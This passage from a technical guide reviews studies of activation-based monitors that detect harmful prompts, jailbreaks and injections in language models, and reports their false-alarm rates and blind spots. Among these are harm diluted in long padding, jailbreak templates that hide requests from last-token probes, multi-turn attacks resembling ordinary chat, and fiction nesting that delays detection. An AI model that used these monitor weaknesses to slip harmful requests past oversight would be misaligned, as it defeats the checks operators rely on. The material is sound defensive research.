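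Mahalanobis distance uses no neighbors and treats all the harmless data as one cluster. If harmless text and harmless images form two separate clusters, an input between them can get a low Mahalanobis distance even though its r₀ would be high.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. LLaVA's activations have 4,096 entries, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values, but 414 examples can vary in at most 413 directions. The measured variance in the other 3,683 directions is zero, so Σ has no inverse. Builders usually add a small constant to every variance so that Σ can be inverted, but the constant alone then determines how much a deviation counts in those 3,683 directions.

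### An easy test and a harder one

Hua and colleagues tested both scores using only 414 harmless questions about images, all from MM-Vet v2, as reference examples. The test set contained the remaining 100 or so MM-Vet v2 questions and attacks from three other collections. They compared the scores with JailDAM, a one-class detector published by Nian and colleagues in 2025.

| Detector | Input to the detector | AUROC |
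|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbors, k = 3 | LLaVA activations | 0.964 |
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA activations | 0.994 |
| Distance to neighbors, k = 3 | FLAVA vectors | 0.887 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA vectors | 0.977 |
| JailDAM | CLIP vectors | 0.955 |

A detector could have achieved these excellent results by recognizing MM-Vet questions, without any information about harm, because all the harmless test inputs came from the same dataset as the reference examples and all the attacks came from other datasets. Mahalanobis distance did almost as well on vectors from FLAVA, a general-purpose encoder, as on LLaVA's activations, which supports this explanation. On a harder benchmark, a logistic classifier trained on FLAVA vectors with both harmful and harmless examples had an AUROC of only 0.617.

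Hua and colleagues then tested JailDAM on increasingly varied harmless data. JailDAM uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained on harmless examples, so it rebuilds similar vectors well, and JailDAM treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of an attack. They trained it on MM-Vet and took all the attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Their harmless test data at first included only MM-Vet questions, and they then added medical questions from the VQA-RAD dataset and text-only instructions.

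| | MM-Vet only | With new harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Precision fell partly because the second test had more harmless inputs. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs, also fell sharply. The medical questions were the main cause. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.099 for MM-Vet questions and 0.158 for attacks, so a threshold low enough to catch a typical attack would also flag a typical medical question. The text-only instructions were also new to JailDAM but had low errors, so reconstruction error isn't a pure measure of unfamiliarity either.

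This is only indirect evidence about nearest-neighbor monitors, because JailDAM uses neither neighbors nor the monitored model's activations. But r₀ has the same weakness in principle, because if the bank contains no medical images, every medical image may be far from its nearest neighbors.

### What harmful examples add

Hua and colleagues tested the value of harmful examples by training a second autoencoder on attacks. They scored each input by the error of the autoencoder trained on harmless inputs minus the error of the one trained on attacks. On their harder benchmark, this raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. At the chosen thresholds, recall rose from 71% to 93%, while the FPR fell only from 27% to 24%.

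The benchmark is harder because both classes change between training and testing. The 1,000 harmless training examples are general instructions, conversations with an assistant and questions about images. The 1,000 harmful ones include direct requests, role-play jailbreaks and two types of attack from the JailbreakV-28K collection. The test set combines attacks from three other sources with a third JailbreakV-28K type, FigStep, which puts the harmful request in an image. Its 1,000 harmless inputs also come from new sources and include 450 questions about photographs and 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous.

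The study's main detectors, KCD and MCD, use activations and examples of both classes. KCD is the difference between an input's neighbor distances to the two classes. MCD instead uses Mahalanobis distances to a distribution fitted to each source dataset. The table shows averages and standard deviations over 20 runs, at the layer where KCD had its lowest average FPR.

| Model and layer | Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Lowest FPR in any run |
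|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16 | KCD | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 94.1 ± 3.6% | 10.1 ± 6.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA, 16 | MCD | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 97.2 ± 1.1% | 15.2 ± 5.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 21 | KCD | 0.963 ± 0.035 | 96.1 ± 2.7% | 17.8 ± 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 21 | MCD | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 98.1 ± 1.0% | 24.8 ± 3.3% | 15.0% |
| InternVL3, 21 | KCD | 0.926 ± 0.041 | 97.5 ± 1.4% | 15.5 ± 4.1% | 10.7% |
| InternVL3, 21 | MCD | 0.962 ± 0.006 | 95.2 ± 0.6% | 17.0 ± 2.7% | 10.4% |

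Both detectors rank new attacks well above most new harmless inputs. Removing KCD's trained projection lowered AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.961 at layer 16 of LLaVA, but from 0.930 to 0.846 at layer 20 of InternVL3. Even with the projection, the average FPRs of 10% to 25% are far too high for a monitor that blocks requests. Hua and colleagues chose the thresholds to balance recall, precision and false alarms on held-out training data, so a stricter threshold would lower the FPR but also lower recall somewhat. Another problem is that the FPR varies between runs. On Qwen2.5-VL, KCD's best run had an FPR of 2.1%, but the average was more than eight times as high.

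The benchmark results include no one-class neighbor score, so the only direct comparison between one-class and two-class detection is the one with autoencoders.

### Attacks that resemble harmless conversations

False alarms are the more visible weakness of a one-class alarm, but it can also miss attacks that look ordinary. SafeMTData contains conversations that begin with apparently harmless requests and become harmful over several turns. Hua and colleagues added between 0 and 50 of these conversations to the training data and tested on 100 others, running each setting five times. When they added none, accuracy on the new attacks was only 11.2%, even though the training data contained 1,000 other harmful examples. They attribute this to the attacks lying close to harmless data. If they are right, a one-class score would miss these attacks too.

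Just 5 to 10 examples fixed this for MCD as well as KCD, with little effect on the older attacks. To explain this, Hua and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples MCD needs of each attack type:

n ≥ C × (r + 1)/ε² × log(2K/δ)

Here r is the number of directions in which the attack type varies, ε is the acceptable error in the score, K is the number of attack types, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. With r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 44C. The constant C is unknown, and the formula fits the observed recovery only if C is between about 0.1 and 0.3. The formula therefore suggests why narrow attack types need few examples, but it couldn't have predicted how many.

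An operator can't repair a one-class monitor this way, because its bank holds only harmless examples. They could lower the threshold or delete the harmless examples near the attack, but either change would cause more false alarms. False alarms are much easier to fix. If the monitor wrongly flags a medical question, the operator can lower that question's r₀ by adding k similar questions to the bank. Because r₀ depends on the k-th nearest example, one harmful input added by mistake has little effect when k is 3 or more.

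### Neighbors compared with Mahalanobis distance

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI compared the two approaches on a different problem, mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano introduced. A detector learns what a model's internal activity looks like when the model behaves normally, then flags cases where the model seems to reach its answer in another way. Because anomalies are defined by the model's own behavior, a harmless prompt can still produce one.

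To create known anomalies, EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer as accurately as it could when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable shortcut when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The detectors' reference examples were activations from easy questions with Alice-type names. The detectors then had to flag Bob-type behavior on hard questions with names that weren't in the reference data.

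The neighbor-based detector was the local outlier factor, which is roughly the distance from an input to its neighbors divided by the usual distance from those neighbors to their own neighbors. An input 0.6 away from its neighbors scores about 2 if examples in that region lie 0.3 apart, and about 1 if they lie 0.6 apart. Unlike r₀, it therefore doesn't penalize an input just because the bank is sparse in that region.

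Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 over ten datasets, compared with 0.846 for the local outlier factor. Mahalanobis distance reached at least 0.988 on seven datasets, but on one about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.568 and the local outlier factor 0.513, both close to chance. The detectors also failed on a dataset where over 95% of the easy reference questions had the answer "true" and over 95% of the hard test questions had the answer "false". This made normal test questions unfamiliar too, which EleutherAI considers a likely reason for the failure.

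The best activation-based result, 0.936, came from a method that analyses a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before scoring them. It combines Mahalanobis distance with distance along the direction in which the batch varies most relative to the reference examples. Many anomalies with the same cause can create such a direction even when no single input looks unusual. The method could help an operator who reviews logs, but a monitor that must score each request as it arrives has no batch to analyse.

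Mahalanobis distance did better than a neighbor-based score in both studies that compared them directly. The comparisons cover only two tasks, but Mahalanobis distance takes little extra work to compute from the same activations, so a builder should include it as a baseline.

### Reducing each input to one angle

LatentBiopsy, the method that Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, proposes, keeps even less information. From 200 harmless prompts, it finds the direction c in which their activations vary most. It then measures the angle θ between c and each new activation h:

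θ = arccos((h · c) / ‖h‖)

LatentBiopsy fits a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to the angles of the harmless prompts. Inputs with less likely angles score higher, so the score ranks inputs by how many standard deviations their angles lie from μ₀. The method uses no neighbors, and scoring takes less than half a millisecond after the model's forward pass.

Llorente-Saguer tested it on three versions each of two small Qwen models, using 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection. The AUROC for separating these from ordinary harmless instructions was between 0.937 and 0.964, and for separating them from 250 XSTest prompts it was 1.000 on all six versions. Harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other, so a score that flagged only larger angles, or only smaller ones, would have failed on one of the families.

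These numbers probably overstate how well the method detects harm. The angles of harmful prompts varied 5 to 9 times less than those of harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer says the simplest explanation is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template, which would make them easy to recognize by form. Llorente-Saguer also used the harmful test set to choose the layer, although AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. The study includes no models from other families and no attacks designed to avoid detection.

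The method worked about equally well on versions of the models whose ability to refuse had been removed, with AUROCs within 0.005 of the instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that the signal isn't just the model preparing to refuse. The method could be detecting harm itself, but it could also be detecting a shared sentence template, which would still be there after refusal was removed.

The fitted bell curve is also unreliable for setting the threshold. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, it implies an FPR of about 3% at 90% recall. But on new prompts from the same dataset as the reference examples, the precision Llorente-Saguer reports at that recall implies an FPR of about 10%.

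### Clusters of harmless responses

Chen and colleagues tested one-class detection on larger models with far more data, about 206,000 harmless examples per model. Their detectors use the activation at the last token of the model's response, so they can act only after the model has finished responding.

Their methods first pass the activation through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites it as 16,384 features of which only about a hundred are active for a typical input. FreqMask-KM groups the harmless examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. It then scores a new input by its distance to the nearest cluster center μ, summed over the kept features:

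s = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

This method resembles nearest-neighbor scoring, but it compares the input with the average of a cluster instead of individual examples. A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, doesn't use neighbors either. It learns which features to keep in each cluster and scores an input by the error in rebuilding its activation.

The table gives averages over three kinds of harmful data: harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. Recall is measured at the threshold that gives a 5% FPR on familiar harmless data. The last column gives FreqMask-KM's FPR at that threshold on two harmless datasets that weren't in its training data, one of everyday sentence completions and one of helpful conversations.

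| Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis recall | FreqMask-KM AUROC | FreqMask-KM recall | FreqMask-KM FPR on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 | 26% | 0.762 | 29% | 92% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.892 | 46% | 0.914 | 68% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 41% | 0.937 | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 46% | 0.915 | 43% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.843 | 42% | 0.900 | 54% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 64% | 0.856 | 26% | 62% |

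Mahalanobis distance did much worse here than on the easy image benchmark and missed 36% to 74% of harmful examples, even though the harmless data were familiar. LearnedMask-LoRA was more consistent, with AUROCs from 0.896 to 0.919 on the five larger models. The results may be somewhat optimistic for a builder who has no attack examples, because Chen and colleagues chose settings by AUROC, which requires harmful examples.

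On new harmless data, the FPR rose from 5% to between 12% and 92%. FreqMask-KM's AUROC also fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 when the new data were included. At 0.265, a random harmless input usually scores higher than a random harmful one. That test also pooled all the harmful examples instead of averaging over the three kinds, so the new harmless data aren't the only reason for the lower AUROC, and the FPR is clearer evidence of their effect.

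A larger reference set of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how closely FreqMask-KM fitted to n harmless examples matches the version fitted to unlimited harmless data. But they note that whether the unlimited-data version can separate harmful inputs from harmless ones also depends on the harmful inputs.

They repaired the detector with a small amount of labelled data by replacing each score s with a·s + b, using separate values of a and b for each cluster. With labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model, and its FPR on the new data fell to at most 4.1%. The repair worked because the new harmless inputs and the harmful ones were concentrated in different clusters, so the adjustment could raise scores in some clusters and lower them in others.

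However, 1% of the harmful data is about 3,100 examples, and a detector that uses them is no longer one-class. With around ten labelled examples of each kind, AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. The harmless examples used for the repair also came from the same two datasets as the test, so a third unfamiliar dataset could cause the same false alarms.

### When a one-class alarm is useful

A one-class alarm is best used to decide which inputs need another check. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, 5,000 of them from a new group of customers. If the monitor has an FPR of 5% on familiar requests and 73% on the new ones, as FreqMask-KM did on Ministral-8B, it flags 4,750 familiar requests and 3,650 new ones. If the service blocks every flagged request, it refuses most of the new customers' requests. If it sends them to a guard model instead, the extra check runs on 8.4% of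 traffic, and a request is refused only if the guard model also flags it.

Inputs that don't trigger the alarm should still go through other checks, because attacks that resemble ordinary conversations don't trigger it either. Chen and colleagues likewise advise against using one-class detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

Blocking or redirecting unfamiliar requests can be reasonable in a service with a narrow purpose. If a company offers an assistant only for tax questions, a request unlike any previous tax question is often outside the assistant's scope, whether or not it is harmful. A reply that asks the user to rephrase causes little inconvenience when the alarm is wrong.

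The alarm can also help a builder find examples for a two-class bank. A builder who reviews the most unfamiliar inputs in the logs will probably find new uses and some new attacks. The multi-turn test suggests that a few labelled attacks can be enough to detect others of the same kind.

r₀ is still worth recording once the bank has both classes. An input with r₀ = 0.5 and r₁ = 0.4, where r₁ is the distance to the k-th nearest harmful example, has the same KCD score as one with r₀ = 1.3 and r₁ = 1.2. The first input is close to examples of both classes, so the bank contains relevant, if mixed, evidence about it. The second is far from everything in the bank, so its score should carry little weight until another monitor or a person has checked the input.

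## Testing on inputs unlike the reference examples

A monitor that works on new prompts from the same collections as its reference bank may still fail after deployment, when users paste in longer documents, attackers bury requests in other text, and topics change. The builder should test one change at a time, because if length, wording and source all differ from the bank at once, the builder can't tell from a low score what to repair.

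| Change | Test | Sign of failure | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The same requests at several lengths | AUROC falls as prompts get longer | A bank of long examples |
| Position of the harm | One harmful passage at the start, middle or end of a harmless text | Recall depends on the position | Readings at several tokens |
| Topic and wording | Harmless rewrites, paraphrases, and sources missing from the bank | Harmless rewrites score as high as the originals | Matched negatives |
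| Generated text | Responses labelled by their own content | Error rates differ from those on prompts | Bank examples from responses |

### Prompt length: the kNNGuard audit

Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on moderation and hallucination detection, with inputs of up to 6,459 tokens. The moderation prompts came from Aegis 2.0, a dataset that covers hate speech, violence, self-harm and other harms. The hallucination inputs came from HaluBench. Each contained a passage, a question and an answer, and the monitor had to flag answers that the passage didn't support. The bank for each task held 50 examples per class, none longer than 256 tokens. The table gives the AUROC of the activation score alone, measured on about 250 to 300 inputs per length range.

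| Task and model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Moderation, Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Hallucination, Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

Average AUROC across the two models fell from 0.742 to 0.554 on moderation and from 0.994 to 0.556 on hallucination detection. An operator who tracked only kNNGuard's blended score could have missed the problem on moderation. The sentence embeddings remained effective on long prompts, so the blend's average AUROC fell only from 0.778 to 0.721.

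Ronchetti gives three causes: activations shift as inputs get longer, the sentence encoder cuts off long texts, and a single vector retains too little of a long document.

Comparing average activations shows the shift. On Qwen3.5-4B, the average activation for short HaluBench inputs with supported answers had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the average for supported answers in the bank. The similarity was 0.18 for medium inputs and 0.26 for long ones. The pattern was the same on Gemma-4-E4B-it.

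A shift like this can make the neighbors uninformative. Write a long prompt's activation as x + c, where c is a shift common to all long prompts and x is the rest. kNNGuard scales stored vectors to length 1, so the nearest example z is the one with the largest value of

(x + c) · z = x · z + c · z

The term c · z is the same for every long prompt. If c is large, this term mostly determines which examples are nearest, so harmful and harmless long prompts get nearly the same neighbors and scores.

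But the shift can't explain all of the results. On both models, the monitor ranked medium inputs better than long ones, even though the medium inputs were less similar to the bank. Part of the shift may also reflect a change of subject, because HaluBench combines six datasets and the short bank came from just one of them. Padding the same inputs to different lengths would separate the effects of length and subject.

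Truncation affects only the embedding score. The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, and HaluBench inputs put the question and answer after the passage, so truncation removed both from 61–66% of medium inputs and from every long one. But embeddings were also close to chance on short inputs, where nothing was cut, and an encoder that can read 32,000 tokens didn't help. On moderation, truncation even helped, because it cut every long prompt to the length of the bank examples.

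The third cause, loss of detail in a single vector, is plausible for hallucinations, where a wrong claim may contradict only one sentence in thousands of words. The audit doesn't test this cause well for moderation, because the harm in long Aegis prompts isn't confined to one place. When Ronchetti scored embeddings of the first, middle and last 256 tokens separately, each gave an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.88.

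### Long banks and window scoring

Ronchetti tried two ways of adding long examples. The first was a mixed bank with 25 short and 25 long examples per class. The second was a pair of separate banks, where the monitor uses the short bank for inputs of up to 256 tokens and the long bank for longer ones. Each of the separate banks has its own mean, standard deviation and layer weights, and choosing between them adds no delay. The last setup adds window scoring, which takes a reading every 256 tokens and at the end of the input, then averages the two highest scores.

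| Average AUROC of the activation score | Moderation, 257–1,000 tokens | Moderation, over 1,000 | Hallucination, 257–1,000 | Hallucination, over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Mixed bank | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.570 |
| Separate banks | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.607 |
| Separate banks and windows | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.632 | 0.562 |

Using separate banks and windows together raised AUROC on long moderation prompts to 0.828, higher than the original monitor's 0.742 on short prompts. Separate banks did not change results on short prompts, while the mixed bank lowered the blended score's AUROC on them by 0.02 to 0.05.

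Ronchetti recommends separate banks as the default, but on medium-length hallucination inputs they did worse than the short bank alone. The long bank held only examples of more than 512 tokens, so neither bank covered lengths from 257 to 512. The two banks also came from different datasets, which may have contributed to the worse result. Builders should make sure each bank includes the lengths it has to score, and should also test a mixed bank.

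Switching to a bank of long examples changes both the examples and the mean that the monitor subtracts, and the audit doesn't separate these effects. A builder can separate them by keeping the short examples but standardizing long inputs with the mean and standard deviation of unlabelled long prompts. If that restores most of the AUROC, the long examples may not be worth the labelling work.

Window scoring failed on long hallucination checks because most readings come before the answer. A 2,000-token input gives eight readings, and usually only the last comes after the answer. The score averages the two highest readings, so the last one counts for at most half, and for nothing if two earlier readings are higher. Even using the last reading alone gave an AUROC of only 0.607.

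Putting the answer before the passage would let every reading draw on the answer. The builder could also run the language model on each part of the passage separately, together with the question and answer. The monitor should then usually keep the lowest risk score among the parts, because one supporting part can be enough to justify an answer. Ronchetti tried a similar split with sentence embeddings and it did not work, but did not try it with the language model's activations.

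### Where in the prompt the harm sits

Long inputs are also difficult for other monitors. Kramár and colleagues found this for trained probes, and Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured the effect of length on 15 guard-model configurations. They inserted a short harmful text into neutral Wikipedia text at the start, the end or one of three points in between, for total lengths of 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, they repeated the harmful text until it filled the same length.

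Average recall fell from 76% to 25% as the neutral text grew, but only from 85% to 68% when the harmful text filled the whole input. Most of the loss therefore came from diluting the harmful text rather than from length itself. Splitting the input into chunks helped because a chunk with the harmful text contains less neutral text.

The same two sets would be a good test for a nearest-neighbor monitor, although Chen, Wu and Hu didn't include one. If recall falls only on the padded inputs, the monitor needs to read activations at more positions. If recall falls on the repeated inputs too, activations have probably shifted with length, and it would be better to start by building a bank of long examples.

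A monitor can also miss harm in a fairly short prompt if the surrounding text changes the final activation. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained small classifiers on the last-token activations of plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested the classifiers on new harmful requests, first alone and then inside jailbreak templates. The harmless prompts used for comparison came from XSTest and sound dangerous. The last two columns give results for a second detector that uses activations from the whole user message.

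| Model | Plain requests caught | Wrapped requests caught | XSTest flagged | Whole message: wrapped caught | Whole message: XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 72% | 23% | 98% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 87% | 33% | 97% | 15% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95% | 64% | 36% | 97% | 6% |

Doda could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the classifier gave a high score to at least one token of the request and a low score to the last token of the prompt. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

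Harmless prompts also contain tokens with high scores, which weakens the case for checking every token. On Llama, the highest token score in an XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998. Flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high caught all the jailbreaks but also flagged all the XSTest prompts.

The whole-message detector avoids this by averaging evidence over tokens. It fits one model to the activation sequences of harmful prompts and another to those of harmless prompts. For a message with T tokens and activations z, its score is

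s = (1/T) × [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless)]

One odd token has little effect on Doda's detector, which recovered 90–95% of the missed jailbreaks with fewer false alarms than the last-token classifier. However, Doda didn't test harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the detector may partly be recognizing the templates. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

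kNNGuard and SALLIE should share the weakness of the last token because they read the same position, but Doda's geometric explanation may not apply to them. The classifiers compress each activation to 64 numbers, which preserves only 2–4% of the squared length of the direction separating missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Neighbor distances use every direction, so they might capture this difference, but the jailbreak could also just be far from both classes. It is unclear from this study whether a neighbor vote would catch more jailbreaks.

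Window scoring can also cause false alarms because, as with repeated checks of a conversation, each extra window gives a harmless text another chance of a high score. Averaging the two highest scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. AUROC within one length range may not show the problem, so the builder should check the false-positive rate at each length and may need separate thresholds.

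### Topic and wording

The monitor may also have learned how harmful prompts are usually phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-token activations from seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

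A badly placed threshold could explain some of these misses, but not all. One classifier on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the harmless instructions in a new dataset but none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Lowering its threshold would have raised its false-positive rate, which was already high.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers flagged 63–92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased rewrites from two of the collections, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%, although the meaning was still harmless. The classifiers also responded to alarming words, flagging 40–80% of harmless XSTest prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases reached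 84–100% accuracy on familiar data without using a language model.

The rewrites probably overstate the false-alarm rate in real traffic, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose harmless words that sounded like the harmful ones, which produced phrases few people would type. Other evidence suggests that activations contain information beyond wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

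A neighbor vote would probably have the same problem, because Wang and colleagues found harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites in the same clusters when they plotted the activations. If a bank contains the bomb question, that question may well be among the nearest examples to the bread question. Wang and colleagues also tried a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network, and all three failed on the rewrites. But the plots show only two directions out of thousands, and the study didn't test neighbors. We don't know how much the rewrites would affect a neighbor vote, or how well the vote would work on unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts.

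kNNGuard's classifying system prompt might reduce the problem. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%. They trained their classifiers on activations from the prompts without that question. A builder can test the idea cheaply by scoring the same rewrites with and without the system prompt.

If the rewrites still raise false alarms, the builder can add some to the bank as matched negatives and test on rewrites of other requests. The test should also include paraphrased harmful prompts, in case the monitor now misses attacks with unusual wording. Some sources should be left out of the bank entirely, and results should be reported separately for each source, since SALLIE's errors varied greatly between sources. Performance can also change considerably in a new application. With a threshold from the training applications,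 Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe flagged 69–94% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, depending on the model.

Every test also needs a baseline that doesn't use the monitored model. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested probes that detect injections against a web-browsing agent. On two kinds of text injection, the probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771, while a baseline using four numbers that describe length and position had an AUROC of 1.000. One of the four was the length added to the clean version of the page. This number is always zero without an injection, and a deployed monitor wouldn't have access to it, so the baseline's perfect score reflects a flaw in the test.

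The probe's AUROC was 0.998 on injections shown as banners in screenshots. But Li and colleagues found no clear evidence that it scored malicious banners higher than gibberish banners in the same place and style. With only 20 test runs, they could have missed a moderate difference.

### Monitoring during generation

A test of response monitoring has to use labels based on the response, because a model may refuse a harmful prompt or give a harmful answer to a harmless-looking one. *ForeSight* (2026) lets the model finish its answer and has a separate evaluator label it. The detector has to predict that label from activations after the first generated token.

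Mallagundla and Patel ran the most direct test of whether detectors trained on text a model reads also work on text it writes. They trained detectors on 7,000 synthetic conversations about seven business topics, then ran them while Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters wrote answers. Most versions of the detectors assigned 90–98% of the generated tokens to a topic the user had asked about. Random labels would have done so for about 38% of tokens, since the conversations covered an average of 2.65 of the seven topics.

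Small weaknesses on written text could become large ones during generation. On the 4-billion-parameter model, one detector's F1 score was 5 points below another's on the kind of text used for training, but 25 points below on the model's own answers. The study had no token-by-token labels for generated text, so it couldn't test whether the detectors detected topic changes at the right place. When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into existing responses, the detectors had to assign the insertions to one of the seven topics, sometimes with as much confidence as for real content. A neighbor vote has the same limitation, because it can only choose among the labels in its bank.

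TrajGuard applies the idea to detecting harmful answers. Liu and colleagues fitted one distribution to activations from 8,000 harmless instructions and another to activations from 10,000 malicious ones, without using any responses. As the model writes, TrajGuard subtracts each token's Mahalanobis distance to the malicious distribution from its distance to the harmless one. It smooths the result over eight tokens, eight layers and earlier scores. If the score stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, generation pauses and an LLM judge, by default the monitored model itself, decides whether to stop the answer.

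TrajGuard reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, averaged over twelve kinds, from 52–75% to 2–10% on four models. It typically stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for attacks that nest the request in layers of fiction. By then, a user watching the text appear may have read part of a harmful answer. An operator can avoid this by holding back the first hundred tokens or so, though this delays the response.

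These results depend on the judge. Without it, TrajGuard raised the false-positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. Liu and colleagues also tried calling the judge every 40 tokens without monitoring activations. This produced the same false-positive rate but added about four times as much delay. They don't report how many attacks that version stopped, so it's unclear whether monitoring activations improves detection or only saves computing time.

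Liu and colleagues set TrajGuard's threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless text, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms. But on Vicuna-7B, TrajGuard called the judge about 6 times per 100 ordinary instructions and 47 times per 100 XSTest prompts. One likely reason is again that TrajGuard scores every token, so each response has many chances to exceed the threshold. Calibrating the threshold on complete responses would avoid this.

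Scores that accumulate over a response need particular care. *TRACE* (2026) estimates a risk q for each token and combines the estimates as

R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

R can never fall. If every token of a harmless response had a risk of 0.001, R would reach 0.63 after 1,000 tokens. The test set therefore needs long harmless responses as well as short ones.

Neither TrajGuard nor the topic detectors use nearest neighbors, so a nearest-neighbor version would need its own test. Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle with a small bank of examples. Comparing one token with 100 examples at nine layers takes about 2.3 million multiplications, while generating the token with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 4 billion. But with 65,000 uncompressed examples at 17 layers, as in SALLIE, the comparisons would take about 2.8 billion multiplications per token.

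Choosing the examples is harder. Examples from prompts may work, as they did for TrajGuard's distributions, but examples from responses are probably safer. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on judged responses predicted behavior better than classifiers trained on other short continuations. Labels for whole responses also aren't enough for a bank of single tokens, because a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. Storing the activations from those sentences as harmful would cause false alarms on ordinary answers that begin the same way. The builder has to mark where the harm starts, at least in the bank's examples and in the responses used to measure how quickly the monitor reacts.

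## Comparing the monitor with trained linear probes

A linear probe and a nearest-neighbor monitor can use the same labelled activations. Training a probe reduces them to weights w and an offset b, which are used to score an activation x as w · x + b, while the nearest-neighbor monitor keeps every example.

### One direction or many local comparisons

A probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along w, so moving the activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score. The score can therefore be unaffected by differences in language, length or style, provided both classes in the probe's training data vary in these ways. A neighbor distance includes all these differences.

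A linear probe uses the same direction for every input. Suppose a high value on one coordinate indicates harm in chemistry questions but is normal in crime fiction. The probe must give that coordinate the same weight in both areas. A neighbor vote can treat the value differently in each, because the nearest neighbors of a chemistry question will mostly be other chemistry questions.

### Why two prototypes make a linear probe

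To see when local comparisons help, take the simplest distance-based classifier, with one average activation, or prototype, per class. Suppose harmful activations have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁, and harmless ones have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The log-likelihood ratio is then half the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances:

log (p₁/p₀) = ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁)

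Multiplying out the brackets gives the term ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. The remaining terms are

log (p₁/p₀) = w · x + b

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = ½(μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀ − μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁)

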